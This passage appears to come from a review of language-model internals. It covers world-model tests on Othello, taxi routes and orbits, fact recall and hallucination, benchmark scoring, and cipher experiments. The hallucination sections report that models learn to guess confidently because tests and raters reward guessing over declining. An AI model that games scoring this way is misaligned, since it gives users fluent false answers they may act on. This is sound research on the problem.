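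These results don't show what happens when the words or roles themselves are unfamiliar. The equation has no vector for a word or role that was missing from the fit, so it can't be used to predict anything about them. McCoy and colleagues used common words that are single tokens in GPT-OSS, and the varied sentences they gave the seven models never placed one relative clause inside another. Yang and colleagues used arbitrary words, but Llama3-70B already had a vector for each of them and did not need their meanings. A model would have to form a suitable filler for a newly coined term that spans several tokens, or a suitable role for a sentence nested more deeply than those in its training text, before it could combine fillers with roles.

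## Othello boards and street maps: tests for a world model

A game or a set of directions describes a situation that keeps changing. According to the world-model account, a language model tracks that situation internally and uses the result to answer questions about it. Researchers have mostly tested this on small networks trained on a single domain, where they know the true situation at every step.

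### A board the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, such as F4 and D6. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc.

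In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. When tested on games that did open with C5, it had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. The best probes got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, while similar probes on an untrained network got about 26 per cent wrong. To find out whether the network used this information, they altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68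 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards no legal game can produce. A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow others would have had little basis for predicting legal moves on such boards.

### Mine and yours

These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, so the network seemed to represent the board in a complicated format. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the format was simple but the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly,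 compared with 75 per cent for those trained on "black", "white" and "empty".

A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. A probe that computes a weighted sum cannot recover the disc's colour, because that requires combining ownership with whose turn it is. The network can predict legal moves without colours, since the rule is the same for both players once the discs are labelled this way. These labels also made editing simpler, because adding the "mine" direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc. The predictions then contained 0.10 errors per position.

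However, the board does not explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. This happened more often as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods.

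### Many local rules

A person can follow a game of Othello by updating the board after every move. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this for a whole game, because each update depends on the result of the previous one. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take one layer per move, and a game can have up to 60 moves.

Researchers who examined the network's neurons in 2024 found that it combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", which makes sense if the move trapped the discs between A4 and D4. The neuron does not apply the same rule to other rows. It also responds in some positions where that label is wrong, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Hundreds of other neurons respond to arrangements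 of discs that make one particular move legal.

The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. But their findings show that the world-model and heuristics accounts can both be true of one network. A network can represent the whole board and still compute it with local rules of thumb, much as language models do arithmetic. If this network works that way, its rare illegal moves should come in positions where those rules give the wrong answer. The researchers proposed this test but had not yet run it.

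### Two routes to the same corner

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence for a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

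Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests and tried them on transformers trained to give directions in Manhattan. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". One transformer learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and another from random walks through the streets.

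Suppose one taxi reaches a corner by driving north and then east, and another reaches it by driving east and then north. If both have the same destination, any continuation possible for one is possible for the other. For each such pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues had the network generate 30 continuations of one route. They then checked whether it also gave every turn in those continuations a probability of at least 1 per cent after the other route, and counted a single disagreement as a failure.

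The network should also tell corners apart. If a continuation is possible from one corner but not from another, the network should accept it only at the first. The table gives the results of these tests and of a detour test, in which the researchers randomly replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns that still left a route to the destination.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
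|---|---|---|
| Top predicted turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection correctly | 91% | 99% |
| Same corner: continuations agree | 10% | 50% |
| Different corners: network tells continuations apart | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

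When there were no detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Testing it only on ordinary trips would not have revealed how badly it handled detours.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their program added a non-existent street only when a route made no sense without one. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was far from recovering the real street map.

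The same tests gave a better result for Othello. A network trained on random games passed the test of equivalent move sequences 98 per cent of the time, while one trained on championship games scored zero. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the moves with random legal ones, the random-game network completed 97 per cent of games without an illegal move, and the championship network completed only 5 per cent. Random training data worked better in both domains, probably because it covers situations that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid.

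### A good map can still give bad directions

A probe could read the location from the random-walk taxi network 99 per cent of the time, but the network failed half of the same-corner tests. Part of the reason is that the same-corner test is much stricter. Thirty continuations of 40 turns each involve 1,200 predictions. If a network got each one right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right only about 30 per cent of the time.

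In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside this network. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Given an intersection and a legal turn, their probes identified the correct next intersection 89 per cent of the time. The network also used its represented position to choose turns. When the researchers changed that position to a corner next to the destination, the network could take the turn from that corner to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

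Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of routes from the same-corner test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network's activations represented the correct corner at the end of both routes. They stopped tracking the position correctly during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98 to 17 per cent.

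The network loses track of its position because it has to fit thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, where their representations overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger than it. The network may then produce a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the rides used to draw the map.

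Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because the network represents intersections similarly when they have the same legal turns. To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. This raised the score on the same-corner test from 52 to 69 per cent and the success rate on a difficult detour test from 63 to 72 per cent. The improvement supports their explanation, but many failures remained.

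The network trained on shortest routes has a poor map. Only 12.7 per cent of its intersections met the standard of 90 per cent accuracy. The earlier probe result of 91 per cent was an average over positions on typical routes, so high accuracy at frequently visited intersections may have masked low accuracy at others.

A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available on inputs like those used to test the probe. A failed coherence test shows that the network behaves unreliably, but not whether the map or the tracking is at fault. Better tracking could help the random-walk network, whereas the shortest-route network would first need a better map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task. Its tests avoided trips that needed longer planning than the training routes,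 so a failure is more likely to reflect a flaw in the map itself.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network could also track a situation well without learning the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R-squared above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, to see whether it would build on Newton's law:

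F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used software to fit a formula to the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

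Accurate predictions do not always require the correct law. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) compare gravity with a force that grows in proportion to distance. In suitable units, both forces equal 1 at a distance of 1, so an object that starts there with the right speed moves in exactly the same circle under either law. No recording of that circle can show which law produced it. If the object instead starts at rest at a distance of 2, the force on it is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the other law.

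The simulated solar systems contained many different ellipses, so the data were more informative than a single circle. But a network can still predict the next point by continuing the ellipse, without computing a force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that whether a network does this depends on how many earlier positions it sees. They trained networks on simpler systems with one planet. A network that saw 100 earlier positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force less precisely. A network that saw only two, which is all that Newton's law requires, represented the force almost exactly. The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions, so choosing the more accurate model would have meant choosing the one that represented the force less precisely.

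Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning caused the failure. When they repeated the experiment, the forces predicted by a linear probe on the original network correlated with the true forces at 0.91. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, and the network lost information about speed and distance as it adapted to that data.

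This shows that the original network contained more information about forces than the fine-tuned one showed in its outputs, but not that the original had learned Newton's law. The probe's forces were still off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula fitted to them had an inverse-square term plus an unexplained remainder. The failure after fine-tuning still matters to anyone who wants to adapt a network to a new task.

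### The same tests on large language models

Vafa and colleagues also tried their coherence tests on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so any further statement must be possible after both descriptions or after neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement, but it treated equivalent descriptions consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters solved 98 per cent of those puzzles and was consistent in 53 per cent of cases. A model failed a case if it answered inconsistently on any of up to five further statements.

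These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The method is still useful, because a user can apply it without seeing inside the model or knowing the correct answer. If two equivalent descriptions lead to contradictory answers, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers are less conclusive, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

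In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the orbit task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appears many times in the models' training text. The experiment used only five solar systems, and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so it mainly shows that a model may fail to recognise when to use a law it has learned.

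Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Michael Lepori and colleagues that language models formed representations from information in the prompt but sometimes failed to use them. The taxi network similarly failed to use a good map reliably, but the finding does not show that overlapping representations are the cause in large models too. Coherence tests are harder to apply to everyday questions. Streets, board games and seating plans have a fixed set of possible situations and exact rules, so researchers can establish when two descriptions are equivalent. But people may disagree about whether two descriptions of a medical history or a legal dispute are equivalent.

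## Recalling facts and inventing them

A network that follows an Othello game can work out the legal moves from the moves so far, but a model asked "When was LeBron James born?" can't work out the date from the question. Unless training has stored the date in its parameters, a model without a search tool can only decline to answer or guess. Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a model a hallucination.

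### How a model looks up a fact

Suppose a user asks a model where LeBron James was born. In early layers, attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token, so the activation at "James" represents this player rather than anyone called James. The middle layers add attributes that the model learned to associate with him in training, such as his sport and birthplace, to that activation. Heads in later layers then select the birthplace and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

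Researchers first traced this route in older models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar route in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They copied activations from prompts about subjects whose facts the model could recall into prompts about subjects whose facts it couldn't, and measured how much this restored the score of the correct answer. The pattern was the same for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

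Some questions need two lookups. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", although the prompt never mentions Texas. The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might find the state first and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues used the same method as for 36 + 59 and found features for Texas that linked the features for Dallas to those that favour the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.

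They then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features that represented California, then activated those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the ones for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as overwriting a partial sum in an addition. If the first lookup wrongly placed Dallas in Oklahoma, the model should answer "Oklahoma City". It might still answer "Austin", though, because it also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas. Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention when the new features did not represent a US state, so the second lookup may be partly specialised for states.

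### Declining by default

Training a model only to continue text does little to make it decline when it lacks an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku without its usual dialogue format, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Such a sentence nearly always continues with a sport, so a sport is a sensible prediction even if the person is unknown. When they used the dialogue format to ask which sport Batkin plays, the model's response was that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

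The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default when a user addresses the assistant and become more active when a name is unfamiliar. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to output "Basketball". When the researchers activated these recognition features for Batkin, the model output a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the recognition features for Jordan, it sometimes output words such as "Hypothetical".

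But a model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. Karpathy's name had activated several of the recognition features, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

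If this is how the model decides, it should invent facts most often when the subject is familiar but the particular fact is missing. The invented facts should also be plausible, because once the model starts to answer, it will predict something typical of the subject.

Ferrando and colleagues had already found a similar signal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They searched the activations for directions that responded to only one of the two groups. One direction responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the non-existent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a check, they tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" direction responded more often to these titles, and the "known" direction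 less often.

The researchers then asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they added the "unknown" direction to its activations, it declined to answer almost every time. When they changed its parameters so that no component could write in that direction, it declined much less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

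Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, but they also controlled refusals in the assistant version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The "unknown" direction also weakened the attention that later heads paid to the name, so it interferes with the lookup as well.

Both groups had to intervene strongly to get these effects. Ferrando and colleagues changed activations by about twice their original size. Lindsey and colleagues could not make Claude decline the Jordan question by activating the unfamiliar-name features, so they think they have identified only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also left out subjects that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, the kind most like Karpathy. The experiments show that the models can tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, but not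 that the models notice when they lack one fact about a familiar subject.

### How often a text predictor has to be wrong

Tracing how a model computed one answer does not show how many false answers to expect. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived a minimum rate of false answers that holds however the model is designed. The minimum applies to arbitrary facts, which do not follow from any rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year the novel *The Shining* came out, 1977, which a model can learn only from text that mentions it. But 36 + 59 = 95 follows from the rules of addition, so the minimum does not apply to it.

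Suppose 20 out of every 100 factual statements in the training text contain a fact that appears nowhere else in it. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then implies that about 20 of the next 100 statements from the same source will contain a fact that isn't in the training text.

In this setting, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often those statements occur in text. About 20 per cent of the statements a calibrated model generates should therefore also be new. The model cannot distinguish true new statements from false ones, and there are usually far more ways to get a fact wrong than right, so nearly all of its new statements will be false.

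The full result, which holds with high probability, is:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of statements in the training text, and MF is the share of those statements whose fact appears only once. Miscalibration is how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in real text. F is the number of arbitrary facts, and H is the number of similar statements that are false.

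If a training text has 1,000,000 statements, 200,000 of which report a fact that appears only once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, then at least about 19.3 per cent of the statements a perfectly calibrated model generates will be false (0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.193). If the miscalibration is 0.1, the minimum drops to about 9.3 per cent.

The other corrections are sometimes larger. A birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives in an ordinary year, so 300 × F/H comes to 0.82. The formula then gives no guarantee, although the same reasoning applies.

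The result depends on calibration, and an assistant does not have to be calibrated in this sense. If it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, the guaranteed minimum rate of hallucination falls. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an experiment that reduced hallucination by deliberately making models less calibrated, concentrating their probability on facts they had learned well. The word "Calibrated" in Kalai and Vempala's title is therefore necessary, because a model that isn't calibrated need not hallucinate at this rate.

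The minimum also depends on how often facts are repeated. Kalai and Vempala roughly estimate that a calibrated model would get about half of its statements wrong when generating details of who did what, when, where and why. But most article titles appear many times, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent references.

The recognition features explain how Claude came to misattribute a paper to Karpathy, an error that was not statistically inevitable. Kalai and Vempala's result explains why a model that only imitates text will produce some false statements, but it does not identify which ones. The traced features do not show how common such mistakes are.

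*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) later extended the argument beyond arbitrary facts by comparing generation with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's hallucination rate is at least twice its error rate on that task, minus corrections for calibration. For example, if a model misjudges 10 per cent of statements, the lower bound on its hallucination rate is 20 per cent before corrections.

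### Grading that rewards a guess

Fine-tuning could teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it, and developers optimise their models to do well on these tests.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25 per cent chance of being right. If it guesses on all 40, it will score about 70 instead of 60.

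If the test deducts p points for every wrong answer, a guess with confidence c earns c − (1 − c)p points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if c is greater than p/(1 + p). The table applies this to the same 100 questions.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Guessing pays above this confidence | Average score with guessing | Score without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
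| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the tests that dominate public rankings. They think adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, because the main tests would still penalise uncertainty.

The calculation assumes that the model can accurately estimate how likely its guess is to be right. If it is as confident about Karpathy's paper as about Jordan's sport, a penalty for wrong answers won't help it choose which question to decline. Human raters can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the raters whose judgements guide reinforcement learning often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing how tests are scored would not remove that preference.

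### Guessing in the strongest models of 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

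Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer thus costs as much as a right one earns, and guessing pays above a confidence of 50 per cent. The hallucination rate is a separate measure:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

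The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. But only 14 per cent of the answers it gave (10 of 70) were wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to a revised set of 3,000 private questions, which left out those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on this set. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

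The published scores are also enough to estimate how many answers these last three models got right and wrong. The final column shows what they would score if a wrong answer lost three points instead of one.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Published net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | 48 | about 13 |
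| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | about 5 | 54 | about 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | about 2 | 46 | about 42 |

Opus 5.5 and Argon have almost the same net score, but Opus 5.5 gives about 17 more right answers per 100 questions and about 15 more wrong ones. Someone who can easily check an answer may therefore prefer Opus 5.5, while Argon may be better for someone who will act on the answer unchecked.

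All of these models lack many of the facts that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks for. Even the most accurate model at the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 68 per cent of the questions correctly. Some ignorance is unavoidable, because no training text contains every fact often enough for a model to learn it. But models vary enormously in how often they give a false answer when they don't know the right one, and those that know more do not necessarily do so less often. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

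The rate can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so the new model did not reduce its guessing simply by declining questions it could answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 per cent in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Argon's rate was 4 per cent less than a year later, though on a different set of questions.

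Differences of this size suggest that a high rate of guessing comes mostly from how developers train their models. They do not contradict Kalai and Vempala's minimum, which applies to models that imitate text, not to models that have learned to decline. But successive models differ in many ways, including size and training data, so these comparisons cannot show which change caused the differences. The rate has also sometimes gone back up, for example from 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on the revised questions.

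How often each model declines to answer explains only part of the spread. Carbon gives about 10 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and only about 3 more wrong ones. Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon but 13 more wrong ones. If Carbon simply declined less often than Argon, most of its extra answers would probably be doubtful, so it must either store more facts or be better at filtering out answers that are likely to be wrong.

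A low hallucination rate is not much use without accuracy. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark in September 2026, at 1 per cent. A program that declined every question would have had a net score of zero, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

Rates from different tests are not comparable either. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and then changed it to 2 per cent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), while Artificial Analysis measured about 50 per cent for the same model.

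Artificial Analysis has also begun to apply the kind of scoring change Kalai and colleagues called for. In the latest version of its overall ranking (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the benchmark contributes up to 15 of 100 points, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. The model in the earlier example would earn 7 of those points by guessing on all 40 uncertain questions and 11 by declining to answer them.

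It is unclear how Argon keeps its rate so low. Coal coke is a familiar substance with an obscure energy content, so recognising the name would not be enough to avoid a false answer. Argon may detect that it lacks the number, or it may be more likely to decline any specialised question. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model for well-known and obscure facts about the same subjects and checking whether it declines only the obscure ones.

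## Ciphers and reworded problems: the effect of how common a text is

A model that has never seen a person's birthday in its training text can only guess the date, but it can decode a word in a shift cipher by following a rule. In this kind of cipher, the writer replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. To decode FDW, we move each letter back three places, so F becomes C, D becomes A, and W becomes T. If we reach the start of the alphabet, we continue from Z, so B becomes Y. If we number the letters from 0 for A to 25 for Z, the original letter is (coded letter − shift) modulo 26.

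The rule is equally simple for every shift, but people use some shifts far more than others. People on online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. Tutorials often use a shift of 1 or 3. In internet text, a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2 and more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12. A program that applied the rule exactly would decode text in every shift equally well.

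### Predicting errors from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed predicting a language model's errors from the task it was trained to do. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, related birds that depend less on hidden seeds. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that, at equal difficulty, models would do worse on rare tasks, on unlikely answers and, to a lesser degree, on unlikely inputs.

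Rare tasks should suffer because the model has had less practice with them. The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. Suppose the coded word is FGNM and the shift is 13, so the correct answer is the nonsense word STAZ. An exact decoder gives every other candidate a fit of zero, so how common those candidates are makes no difference. But if a network decodes imperfectly, it might give STAZ a fit of 0.9 and STAY a fit of 0.01. If STAY is 1,000 times as common as STAZ, it is then about 11 times as probable. McCoy and colleagues expect models to behave much as if they did this calculation, though they do not claim that models actually carry it out.

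To vary the probability of an answer, the researchers took sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped in less likely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the words of the new sentences. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores from 2023, when it was OpenAI's strongest model.

| Task | What varied | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
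|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is fluent, so a reader who saw only that answer would have no reason to doubt it.

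GPT-4 processes tokens rather than letters, but it spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so these failures were probably not caused by ignorance of spelling. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for the answer without written steps, which lowered the scores. This does not undermine their conclusion, which is only that unlikely cases are harder for a model than likely ones, not that they are impossible.

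### Three influences on the same answer

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used the cipher to find out what kind of procedure produces these errors. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter strings at every shift from 1 to 25. The strings ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

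Without written steps, GPT-4 got nothing right for most shift sizes. When it wrote out the decoded letters one at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32 per cent. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

A model that applied the rule exactly would decode every shift correctly. A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes should become less accurate as the shift grows to 13, then more accurate again, because it can count in whichever direction is shorter. Undoing a shift of n takes min(n, 26 − n) steps, so a shift of 25 takes only one step forward. A model that learned mainly from examples of common shifts should do best at 13, the most common shift, where a model that counts should do worst. A bias toward likely text should make ordinary words easier to decode than nonsense.

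All three factors affected GPT-4's accuracy, which fell between shifts of 1 and 12, jumped at 13 and rose again towards 25. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 likely words but only 26 of 100 unlikely ones. Each factor had a clear effect of its own in a statistical analysis that included all three. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

The letters that GPT-4 wrote as intermediate steps did not always match its final answer. The table shows how often each was right, out of 100 words per row.

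| Words and shift | Steps and answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps and answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely words, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Unlikely words, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Likely words, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely words, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 4, GPT-4 gave the right answer after wrong steps for 34 of the likely words, and a wrong answer after right steps for 7. For unlikely words, the counts were 1 and 14. This preference for likely text therefore helps with ordinary words but causes errors when the correct answer looks like a typo, as a part number or a rare surname might. Right answers after wrong steps were more common with a shift of 13, perhaps because GPT-4 had seen enough rot-13 to decode the word without relying on the steps.

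Other errors suggest that GPT-4 was following a procedure. With a shift of 23, the coded letter D stands for G, which is 23 places back or three places forward. GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the two directions, which would turn D into A, three places back. There is no particular reason why a system that only retrieved similar text would make this mistake. Accuracy also depended on the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps. When Prabhakar and colleagues had it write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about the level it had reached without steps.

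An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows both influences in one answer. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It answered "ranker zlmqwe", turning the first string into an English word but decoding the second correctly, even though the second is nonsense that the model is very unlikely to have memorised.

A model's sensitivity to frequency shows that the statistics of text influence its answers, but does not show that it lacks a procedure. A procedure that is sometimes uncertain, combined with a bias toward common text, produces the same gap between likely and unlikely answers as retrieval does. Researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as errors that increase with the number of steps.

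### What training for reasoning changed

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the company's first model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version. The preview did much better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

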